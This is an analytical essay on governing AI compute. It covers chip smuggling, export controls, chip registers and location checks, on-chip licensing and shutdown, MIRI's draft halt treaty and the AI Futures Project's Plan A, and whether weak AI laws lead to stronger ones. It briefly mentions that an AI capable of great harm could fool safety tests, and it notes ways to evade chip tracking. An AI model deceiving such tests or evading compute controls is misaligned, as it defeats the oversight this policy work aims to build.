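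In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion of servers and AI technology to China, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Russian state media report citing NBC. If each chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, that would be about 60,000 chips. A developer that received all of them could train a model at 10²⁶ FLOP in under two months. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and the company Megaspeed, and says some of those chips may have gone to China.

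These are allegations, and they don't show how much smuggling goes undetected. But the alleged quantities are large enough to matter for frontier training. If American officials can lose track of this many chips, they cannot yet enforce a worldwide halt.

### Whether export controls gain time

The controls cover chipmaking machines as well as chips. Without ASML's best machines, Chinese factories have to print each layer of an advanced chip in several passes on older equipment, which ruins more of the chips. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis from early 2025, cites a report that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had raised the usable share of Huawei's AI chips from 20% to 40% within a year, which would double the same factory's output. Huawei also relied on Korean memory. The United States restricted it in December 2024, but the plan had leaked six months earlier, so Huawei had time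 to stockpile.

The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies lead by four to eight months, but the estimate doesn't measure how much of that lead the controls caused. To estimate roughly how large a lead the controls could cause, suppose they leave Chinese developers with a tenth of the compute they would otherwise have, but those developers learn of new algorithms as soon as everyone else. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and compute grows fourfold, their combined improvement is 24-fold a year, and a tenfold shortage puts the Chinese developers about nine months behind. Even a hundredfold shortage would put them only about a year and a half behind.

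The true effect could be larger, because a country with a tenth of the chips can also run only a tenth as many AI researchers once AI does most of the research. It could be smaller if Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models or steal the models. Either way, export controls on their own probably gain months to a year or two.

The case against chip controls is that they give China a reason to build an industry nobody else can restrict. Chinese chip designers who can't buy from TSMC have to use SMIC, so SMIC gains customers and practice. As of early 2025, Japan and the Netherlands had refused to stop their companies from servicing machines already in Chinese factories. The companies argued that if they stopped, Chinese engineers would take over the work and China would need foreign toolmakers even less. They had sales to protect, but the argument is plausible. Rhodium Group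 thinks American policymakers already accept that the controls will speed up Chinese self-reliance.

China was subsidising its chip industry before 2022, so it would probably have become able to make its own chips eventually anyway. If the most dangerous stage of AI development comes within two or three years, a chip shortage now matters more than a stronger Chinese industry later. China's future ability to make its own chips matters much more if a halt has to last for decades.

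Export controls also don't stop American companies from building a dangerous AI. In the best case described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), strong export controls and very strong security around model weights leave the United States so far ahead that it can control frontier development through its own laws, at least for a while. If American companies use that lead to race one another, the controls mostly determine which country faces the danger first.

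### Registers and location checks

No worldwide register of chips exists. A register would record each chip as it left the factory and every later change of owner, making it harder for a front company to collect thousands of chips unnoticed. It would not show what the chips were being used for, and it would miss any sold before it began or made in a country that refused to take part.

Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many unremarkable-looking sites. They think inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras, if the owners let them in.

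Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 5% of a large stock is missing, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. But the visit has to be a surprise, or the owner can borrow replacements for the day. Nuclear inspectors already use surprise visits for this reason. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, makes a similar complaint in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* about one of the bills behind the tracking measures in Congress. The March 2026 version calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be unannounced, and it lists them as only one of several options. It also gives officials up to a year to require any security mechanism.

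Another option in the bill is a location check that works at a distance:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret digital key.
2. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with the key and sends it back.
3. The server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within ten milliseconds means that the chip is at most about 1,000 km away by cable.
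4. Servers in other places repeat the test to narrow down the location.

A chip can appear farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but it can't appear closer. The check would therefore reveal that a chip sold to Malaysia is no longer near Malaysia. It would miss a chip that stays in Malaysia and is used by a Chinese customer over the internet. A thief who extracted the key could also put it in another computer near the server and ship the chip anywhere.

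Nvidia's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. It already sells a monitoring tool that could indicate which country a customer's chips are in. Both accounts may be right, because reporting the location of an honest customer's chips is easier than catching a customer who is dishonest about it.

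### Limits built into the chip

A chip could also restrict its own use. Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it has a valid licence, digitally signed by an authority, for a fixed number of operations. An H100 performs about 10²¹ operations in a month of training. If each licence covered that many operations and the authority stopped issuing licences, every busy chip, including any that had been smuggled, would stop within about a month.

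Remote shutdown is faster than licensing but easier to evade. The authority sends a signal that switches the chips off, and an owner who expects this can disconnect them from the network first. A licensed chip stops working when its license expires, even if it is disconnected, so licensing would be a more dependable way for a government to halt training.

Other designs would allow some uses and prevent others. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. The slow connection would be enough to answer users' questions in text, but not for the group to join efficiently in a large training run. Engineers could probably build this with small changes to existing technology. One group could still perform 10²⁴ FLOP by itself in about eight months, and it could run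 copies of an existing model that do AI research. The limit would therefore hinder recursive self-improvement less than it would hinder large training runs.

A more flexible version adds a secure processor that monitors the main chip, saves samples of its memory and controls which other chips it can connect to. An enclosure destroys the chip if anyone tries to open the enclosure. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Most of the methods they reviewed needed years of development.

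### Privacy, tampering and misuse

Privacy is a weak objection to location checks, which need to reveal only a chip's rough position. It is a stronger objection to a processor that records a chip's memory, because the record could contain a company's trade secrets or its customers' conversations. Designers hope the processor can confirm that the chip is doing what its owner declared without revealing anything else, but inspectors would have to trust that nobody had built in a hidden way to read more.

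Tampering is a bigger problem. Most smugglers could not extract a key from a well-protected chip, but a government with a good laboratory and thousands of chips to practise on might. If each chip has its own key, extracting one doesn't expose the others, and extracting each key may cost more than the chip is worth. A design flaw shared by every chip would be far worse. On-chip mechanisms are therefore likely to work better against companies and criminals than against a great power, whose data centres would still need human inspectors.

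A government could also misuse its control. If the United States could switch off any Nvidia chip in the world, it could threaten to do so in a trade dispute, and a hacker who stole its keys could make the same threat. Foreign buyers would then have good reason to prefer Chinese chips, which would weaken the control. Three companies that make location technology told Congress that better verification would increase exports by speeding up approvals. But they would profit from the bill, and their argument applies much better to a location check than to a shutdown switch.

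The rules for issuing licences can reduce the danger. Suppose three governments each hold a key. If a chip accepts a licence from any one of them, no government can switch off another's computers, and a halt requires all three to stop issuing licences. If a chip needs licences from all three, any one of them can impose a halt, justified or not. The first rule protects better against coercion, while the second protects better against a government that keeps developing AI when the others want to stop.

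### A pause button and an off switch

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, combined these measures in a proposal to stop all training above a compute threshold. Their "Compute Pause Button" has three parts: limits built into chips, a system for tracking chips and their buyers, and laws on who may make and sell chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect the proposal to fail if any part is missing. For example, people could easily evade the laws if chips weren't tracked, and tracking alone would only record what people did. An expert panel would lower the threshold as algorithms improved.

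Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ FLOP as a possible initial ceiling and, for data centres, a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s. That capacity is far too high to enforce the ceiling, because a thousand H100s, with a hundredth of the capacity, could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about ten months. Inspectors would therefore have to track clusters of a thousand chips or fewer. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that not all of the technology is ready, and they don't assume that governments want to use it.

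MIRI's 2025 research agenda, by Barnett and Scher, develops the idea of an off switch, the capacity to halt AI development on demand, which Bourgon had described as a fallback. Barnett and Scher want governments to build it before agreeing that a halt is necessary, and they think even people who doubt that alignment is hard should want humanity to have the option. They want researchers to study, among other things, how chip controls could sustain a long moratorium, which chips governments would have to monitor during it, and what governments could control besides compute.

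The value of an off switch depends on how likely governments are to use it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the major powers decide to halt within a few years, and that a halt has a 20% chance of working if they improvise it and a 60% chance if they have prepared. Preparation then raises the chance of a successful halt from 4% to 12%. If the chance that they ever decide to halt is 1%, the same preparation adds less than half a percentage point. This kind of chip control is a partial measure that is useful almost entirely because it makes a decisive one possible, so people who expect governments never to agree have little reason to value it.

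Some parts of the off switch are more necessary than others. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors with enough access can often replace advanced technology, and a government can cut the power to a data centre without any special chip. But it can't inspect or disconnect chips it doesn't know about. Tracking is therefore closer to a precondition for a halt than remote shutdown is, and it is also less open to abuse.

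Tracking chips also becomes harder the longer governments wait. If the world's stock of AI chips triples each year, governments that start tracking new chips in two years will have nine times as many unregistered chips to find as they would today. If they started now, in two years they would know where eight of every nine chips were. But the remaining ninth would still be as large as today's entire stock, which was enough to train every current frontier model.

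Barnett and Scher rate a path from an off switch to a halt as low risk for loss of control of AI, misuse and war, but medium risk for locking in a bad regime. They describe it as difficult and not a complete strategy. Because they favour the plan, their medium rating deserves attention. An off switch would also be part of what Bostrom called turnkey totalitarianism, and a promise to use it only in an emergency would bind later governments no better than other promises do. A register and location checks would give a government that broke the promise much less power than an off switch, which is a good reason to start with them.

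## International agreements to halt or slow development

With a chip register, governments would know where the world's AI chips are, but they would still have to agree on what people may do with them. Such an agreement is the main candidate for a decisive intervention that doesn't give one country or company power over all the others. The two most detailed proposals differ on whether AI should keep improving while the agreement lasts. MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 would halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI, perhaps for decades. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, from July 2026, would let development continue slowly under inspection.

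### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues would ban all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and inspectors would monitor them. Smaller runs would not need approval, and people could keep using existing models.

Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or other chips with the same total computing power, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running constantly, they would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a group with that many chips could not easily break the ban. But they would pass 10²² operations in under three weeks, so the chip limit does much less to enforce the lower threshold.

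Governments would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Scher and colleagues don't think voluntary declarations would be enough, because the Chinese and American governments would each assume the other side was hiding chips. They want to find old chips as well as track new ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

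Phones and home computers are poorly suited to evading such monitoring. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run on scattered machines has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that used AI chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model this way would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers.

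The agreement has to be worldwide because developers outside it would catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would draw level in about six months. If China paused too, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. The AI Futures Project estimates that the Chinese company would need about a year, but neither six months nor a year is long enough for someone who thinks alignment may take decades. Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China could bring in nearly every other country by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing sanctions where that fails.

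They would also ban research that makes frontier AI more capable, though they admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. Without such a ban, better algorithms would weaken the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling. Even at the threefold yearly gain they assume, a training run at the ceiling could after four years match one that takes about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. A single discovery could also undo years of planning, since the transformer design alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

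### Catching forbidden research

A ban on research is harder to verify than a ban on large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 methods that might help. These methods have to work against secret government projects, established AI companies, and academics or small groups who continue despite the ban.

Small experiments are the main difficulty in enforcing a halt. Scher cites an analysis that found researchers had developed about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100 chips. MIRI's draft agreement would let anyone keep up to 16 without monitoring, and Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so anyone trying to advance the frontier would eventually need larger experiments, which inspectors are more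 likely to find.

The number of people able to do this research is also small, probably in the tens of thousands. Governments could interview them and pay whistleblowers. The US financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could work full time inside AI companies, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI could review a company's code and report only violations, which would keep trade secrets from human inspectors, but they would have to be sure that nobody had tricked the AI or hidden code from it.

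Some precedents are weaker than they look. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member country can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which can't refuse. No country has used this right. It may still deter cheating, but nobody knows whether governments would use a similar right against a great power's data centres.

Scher guesses that criminalising frontier research would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, a hundredfold gain in efficiency that now takes 2.6 years would take 26 years at a tenth of the effort. Progress would probably slow by less than that, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas.

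The guess also depends on humans doing most of the research, because the threat of prison doesn't deter a copied AI system running on hidden chips. Scher expects AI to do much of the research by the time any agreement takes effect, and considers AI systems doing research much harder to detect than human researchers. An agreement signed before AI does much of the research would be easier to verify, which is a strong reason not to wait for proof that AI has automated its own development.

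### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a story of what governments ought to do. In the story, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would have arrived in 2030 without the plan. Thomas Larsen, a member of the group, described this as spreading development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

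Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the plan, explains the main steps:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips.
2. They find the existing chips. The AI Futures Project thinks they could locate 98.5% of them.
3. They move nearly all the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can check what the other is doing. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready.
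4. They raise the permitted level of AI capability together, reaching systems about as good as the best human experts around 2035.
5. They hold AI near that level while people and AI systems work on alignment, and allow superintelligence only once they are very confident that it is safe.

Companies would also publish nearly all their research. Rivals could then copy new algorithms, making them less profitable, and outsiders could judge whether a system was safe. Publication would also help covert projects. One co-author estimates that about 38% of all progress would leak to them under full publication, compared with 7% under the strictest secrecy. Under that secrecy, however, the public would learn almost nothing relevant to safety.

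The plan relies mostly on adding compute to make AI more capable, because data centres are much easier to guard than ideas. Companies would also keep their models' weights secret. *AI 2040 transparency plan* warns that leaked weights would greatly speed up covert projects.

### Stopping or slowing

Plan A favors its own proposal over a full stop, mainly on the grounds that no agreement is likely to last. Astral Codex Ten points to the American and Russian treaties on nuclear arms, which held for decades but lapsed in 2026, and to the nuclear deal with Iran, which held for barely two years. If an agreement on AI fails after three years, researchers working under Plan A will have spent those years studying more capable systems and using them for alignment research. A three-year stop would have given them more time than a race, but much less help from AI.

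A covert project may also gain more from a full stop. Under Plan A, a project with 100,000 hidden chips would remain far behind companies operating legally, but if everyone else stopped, even slow progress would eventually put it ahead. Some supporters of a stop would reduce this danger by dismantling the factories that make AI chips, along with many of the chips. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. However, they chose to keep existing chips so that people could go on using today's AI.

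Nate Soares of MIRI calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts it would work. In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he argues that people working on alignment with AI systems are likely to converge on wrong answers. He thinks that probably nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people under pressure to continue are unlikely to accept this. He does think attempting Plan A might produce enough evidence of danger to persuade world leaders to stop.

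A stop on all new training is also a simpler rule to follow than one that lets AI improve whenever it is safe. Under the second rule, regulators would have to judge new systems correctly for years, and one wrong approval could be fatal. A co-author of Plan A concedes that governments are less likely to mishandle a stop, at least at first, and says that a stop might be the better plan if the agreement were very unlikely to break down.

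The two plans also have more in common than their supporters' arguments suggest. Plan A begins with a pause of roughly a year. MIRI's draft allows development to resume once alignment researchers have had years of success, experts agree that their methods work, and governments can control misuse. Governments could start with the stop that both plans include and decide later how long to continue it. By then they might know more about whether AI systems do useful alignment research, the main question on which Plan A differs from Soares.

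### Breakdown and covert projects

One of Plan A's authors estimates a 35 to 40% chance that an international slowdown collapses or becomes much less effective within five years, and about a 50% chance within ten. On these figures, an agreement that survived the first five years would have about a 20% chance of failing in the next five. Even if that lower rate continued, a new agreement would have only about a one-in-five chance of lasting thirty years, which is a serious problem for anyone who thinks alignment will take that long.

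One author's median estimate is that a competently run Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. In the scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, so the project would have about a million, enough to finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about three days. The project would still have only about a hundredth of the compute that legal companies use for AI research, so it would normally progress much more slowly. But those companies will be holding back, and another author estimates a roughly 20% chance that a covert project overtakes legal development or comes close enough to force others to act.

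*Additional research for Plan A* reports that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. If the risk of a covert project and the risk of the agreement breaking down were independent, an agreement would have about a 40% chance of avoiding both for ten years. The figure could be nearer 50%, because discovering a covert project might itself cause a breakdown. One co-author estimates that a well-run slowdown greatly improves humanity's chances, so such an agreement could be worth having despite the poor odds that it would last.

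The damage from an agreement's collapse depends on how much compute has accumulated while it was in force. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that under Plan A the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make a runaway burst of AI research about five times as fast. A burst that would have taken a year before this growth would take two weeks if the agreement failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed in 2040. Anyone able to start one in secret could have superintelligence before the others noticed.

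Forethought would instead freeze the construction of data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. Better software is more likely to leak, and may produce systems whose reasoning people can't read, so Forethought isn't sure that this would be safer. But a government can always build more data centres later, while it would find it very hard to tear down those it had already built. That is a good argument for not expanding compute at first. The argument is weaker for someone who thinks a race would almost certainly end in catastrophe anyway, since a faster race couldn't make things much worse.

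### Enforcement and overwhelming power

An agreement also needs a way to stop any cheating that inspections reveal. Under MIRI's draft, countries would first try diplomacy and economic sanctions. If those failed, they could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt a project heading for superintelligence. Abecassis, a co-author, compares the agreement to the defensive military coalitions that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

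Under such an agreement, the United States and China together would have overwhelming power over a small country that wanted to build superintelligence. They could cut off its chips and, in the last resort, attack it. But neither could use the agreement to overpower the other, and both would have a say in how they used their joint power. The arrangement therefore rests on Yudkowsky's premise that stopping everyone takes great power, but it divides that power between rivals. It could still go wrong if the rivals disagreed. If both had to consent to any change in the limits, either could block a tighter limit that better algorithms had made necessary.

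Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the powers to monitor chips and track researchers. They reply that, without an agreement, between one and ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is near, but otherwise governments would be taking on dangerous powers to prevent a concentration of power that wasn't imminent.

An agreement is harder to enforce against one of its two leading members. In Plan A, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China builds its own in Canada. Each country's chips also need regular coded messages from the other to keep running. If one side cheats, the other destroys the cheater's data centres. One critic quoted by Mowshowitz can't imagine Canadian voters agreeing to host Chinese data centres that would be a soft target for the United States.

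Forethought's more serious objection is that the threat to punish cheating may not be credible. The fear of retaliation that keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other would here discourage a country from punishing a cheat. If the United States broke the agreement and China destroyed its data centres, China would lose its own in return, and under the full plan both would lose most of their AI-powered industry. The strike might not even stop the American project, which might already have copied its weights elsewhere. China could easily prefer to race. Making the threat credible is harder still with three powers, because one of them might have to trust a rival to punish the third.

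Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems decide whether to strike, without human approval. That would make the threat more credible. But it would also put an AI in charge of a weapon meant to prevent people from losing control of AI, and an error or a successful hack could destroy much of the world's industry.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had proposed a similar form of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that any country seeking dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that this expectation could keep every country from trying. The proposal's main attraction is that it doesn't require a treaty first, because rivals already spy on one another and fear being overtaken.

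Critics of deterrence through the threat of sabotage doubt that a state would notice a rival's decisive step in time, particularly if it came from better software rather than a visible new data centre. They also point out that nobody has agreed which step would justify sabotage, and that the target might mistake the sabotage for the start of a war. An agreement with inspections would help by defining the forbidden step and making it easier to detect. Deterrence is therefore more plausible as a last resort for enforcing an agreement than as a replacement for one.

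### What the United States and China have done

President Trump and President Xi met for three days in Washington in September 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. They also set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which scheduled the next exchange for November at the latest. The White House's statement said the dialogue was about "super intelligence", a phrase that Berkowitz (2026) puts in quotation marks in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Trump administration uses the phrase for all AI, so the dialogue is less specific than it sounds.

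Neither the United States nor China accepted a limit on its own AI development at the Trump-Xi summit. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump said of the regulation of advanced AI that he would "leave it exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Two days after the summit, China described dialogue with the United States as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (*China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, The Express Tribune, 2026). Even if sincere, these statements do not show that either government wants a halt.

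The incident channel is still useful, because it lets each side explain an accident before the other mistakes it for an attack. It also fits MIRI's plan, which begins with measures to build confidence and adds binding limits later. But those limits can be slow to follow. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their nuclear hotline in 1963 and took another nine years to agree on limits for long-range missiles.

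China has also shown little interest in limiting its nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association quotes a Pentagon assessment that Beijing has "no appetite" for arms control talks. This is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because China has far fewer warheads than the United States and a freeze could lock in that disadvantage, whereas Plan A would let China catch up in AI. In its scenario, the United States has 80% of the world's AI compute and China has 8% before the deal. By 2040 the shares are 35% and 20%, and China has access to nearly all American research.

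Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that what would attract Beijing to those terms may make them unacceptable in Washington. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Even if inspectors could verify an agreement perfectly, the two governments would still have to settle who gave up what. Forethought adds that if Plan A broke down, China would be in a much better position to win the race that followed, which might end in a single global dictatorship.

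The American defence think tank NIPP (2026) rejects the comparison with arms control altogether. It says AI is a general-purpose technology, not a class of weapons that inspectors can count, and that China, which is behind, gains by slowing everyone else while it tries to speed up. This is a strong objection to an unverified promise but a weaker one to an agreement that also binds China, particularly since inspectors can count the compute and chip factories that NIPP considers central to the competition. The comparison with arms control does fail for some uses of AI. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds workable ways to verify some agreements but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Negotiators would probably do better to concentrate on large data centres.

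Public support is harder to judge. Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports building it. The signatures show that many people care, but they don't measure what most voters think or would give up for a ban. Many informed people don't believe that superintelligence is close, and Mowshowitz calls this the strongest and loudest objection to Plan A. People who hold that view have little reason to accept the burdens of either plan.

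Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but concede that the political will doesn't exist. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on Plan A, also considers that plan unlikely to happen, though he thinks a partial or badly executed version would still be worth having.

Time is also short. In the scenario, a new American president adopts the plan in 2029, only about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. If AI advances faster than the scenario assumes, governments might have to sign an agreement before the best monitoring technology is ready. They would then have to rely on inspectors visiting data centres, who could check much more easily that a site had stopped all training than that it was training only safe systems. The stricter agreement may therefore be the only one that governments could verify in time, even though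 it is more demanding.

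## Whether modest rules lead to stronger ones

No government has adopted MIRI's draft or Plan A. Existing AI laws mostly require companies to publish their safety plans and report accidents, which does little to stop a dangerous project. Supporters of these laws often argue that a weak rule now makes a strong one more likely later.

### The case for starting small

One advocate of a worldwide ban on superintelligence, who examined this argument in 2026, expects weak rules to reduce the danger of misalignment only slightly. A compulsory safety test might catch a serious problem, but an AI clever enough to kill everyone could probably also fool the test.

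The indirect effects look more promising. Tests give officials information about what models can do, which lawmakers could later use to decide when a company must shut a model down. Before governments can impose a ban, they also need some capacity to enforce it. They have to know who is able to build advanced AI, and a chip register would help with that. If an AI does something alarming before it does something irreversible, published test results and protection for whistleblowers make it more likely that the public finds out. Politicians who have passed one AI law may also find the next one less radical.

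Weak rules also have drawbacks. Campaigning for a disclosure law takes time that could go toward campaigning for a ban, and politicians may tire of the subject and feel that they have already dealt with it. One advocate looked for evidence on whether small changes lead to large ones, found it inconclusive, and concluded that weak rules are good but strong ones are a lot better.

A weak rule's effect on the chance of getting a stronger one can easily matter more than its direct effect. Suppose a weak rule raises humanity's chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points on its own, and a strong rule would raise it by 30. If the weak rule makes the strong one one percentage point more likely, that adds another 0.3 points. If it makes the strong one a point less likely, because politicians lose interest, the weak rule does more harm than good. Someone who wants a ban therefore needs to know whether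 a weak rule makes one more or less likely, even if the effect is small.

### Small requests and large ones

Psychologists have studied a similar effect in individuals, called the foot-in-the-door technique, since 1966. A person who agrees to a small request may become more willing to agree to a larger one. *To comply or not comply* describes an experiment in which researchers telephoned people with eight survey questions and later asked them to answer thirty for a different organisation.

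The foot-in-the-door effect is weak. A 1983 meta-analysis by Beaman and colleagues, *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research*, found mixed results, some opposite to the predicted direction. Another meta-analysis, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, found that even under the best conditions, the correlation between getting a small request first and agreeing to a larger one was 0.17. If half the people in an experiment agree to the large request, this correlation means that roughly 58% of those who got the small request first agree, compared with 42% of the others.

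The same meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.15 for the opposite technique, in which someone asks for too much, is refused and then asks for less. If these results applied to politics, campaigners would have about as much reason to demand a worldwide ban and then settle for a disclosure law as to start with the disclosure law and ask for more later. But legislatures rarely act quickly, and the opposite technique worked only when the second request came soon after the first.

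Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, found that several psychological processes affect compliance, including a wish to be consistent and a resistance to pressure. These can have opposite effects, which may be why the results vary so much.

None of this research is good evidence about legislation. According to Macmillan Learning, the first 1966 experiment used 156 housewives in Palo Alto. A legislature has no self-image to keep consistent, and its members may lose their seats between the first vote and the second. Companies also have time to lobby against stronger rules. The experiments show that the effect isn't reliable even in individuals, so it can't be assumed in a legislature.

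### Ozone, nuclear tests and germ weapons

The ozone treaties are the most encouraging precedent. In 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on the chemicals that destroy ozone. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required them to halve production of the main ones, CFCs, by about the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 developed countries moved that date to 1996.

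Fear might have led governments to agree to limits even without the convention. Two months after they signed it, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and chemical companies were developing substitutes. The convention still probably saved time, because its signatories had already planned talks on a protocol when the news arrived.

The Montreal Protocol is better evidence that modest rules can lead to stronger ones. It requires regular scientific reviews and lets a two-thirds majority tighten existing limits for every member, without each country having to ratify the change. A weak rule is more likely to become a strong one if it includes a procedure for strengthening it.

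Nuclear test bans took much longer. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Negotiators finished a treaty banning all nuclear tests 33 years later, and it has never entered into force. The large nuclear powers did stop explosive testing in the 1990s, but the end of the Cold War explains this at least as well as the 1963 treaty does.

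The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty may have delayed a full ban. It ended most of the radioactive fallout that had frightened the public, and the two superpowers then conducted more tests underground than they had conducted in total before 1963. This looks like regulation fatigue, but it isn't proof, because the superpowers also disagreed about inspections and might not have accepted a full ban in 1963 anyway.

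The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a weak agreement that has not led to a stronger one. It bans biological weapons but has never had inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme after signing it. Countries negotiated over inspections from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, partly to protect its companies' secrets and its own defensive research. American officials might have rejected inspections in 1972 too, so the weak treaty didn't necessarily prevent a stronger one.

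Three cases can't show how often weak agreements grow stronger, especially since people tend to remember the successes. But they suggest checking whether an AI law includes a way to tighten it later, and whether the first rule removes the harm that made people want a second one.

### The laws in force

California's SB 53 is a weaker successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required large developers to undergo yearly outside audits and be able to shut their models down. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, leaves out both requirements. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but the law sets no standard for their methods. They must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and must not silence whistleblowers. The maximum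 penalty is $1 million per violation, according to ZwillGen.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, criticizes the law for having no systematic way to check whether companies comply. It also quotes Newsom's admission that the bill "does a little, not enough."

SB 53 has a small version of Montreal's provision for tightening limits. A state department must recommend updates every year (California Governor's Office, 2025), though the legislature still has to pass them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy and credits it with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois.

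New York's RAISE Act is a less encouraging example than that suggests. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. The original version would have prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after changes that removed that prohibition and brought the law much closer to SB 53, though the final version does require companies to report incidents within 72 hours. California's weaker law gave the governor a ready alternative to the stronger text. This counts against the ban advocate's argument that supporting SB 53 or the RAISE Act had no downside because neither was competing with a stronger bill.

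The European Union has gone further than any American state. Its AI Act came into force in 2024, its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test models, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement followed the duties only because legislators had written both into the same law, which is evidence for scheduling the stronger step in advance rather than relying on a later legislature to add it.

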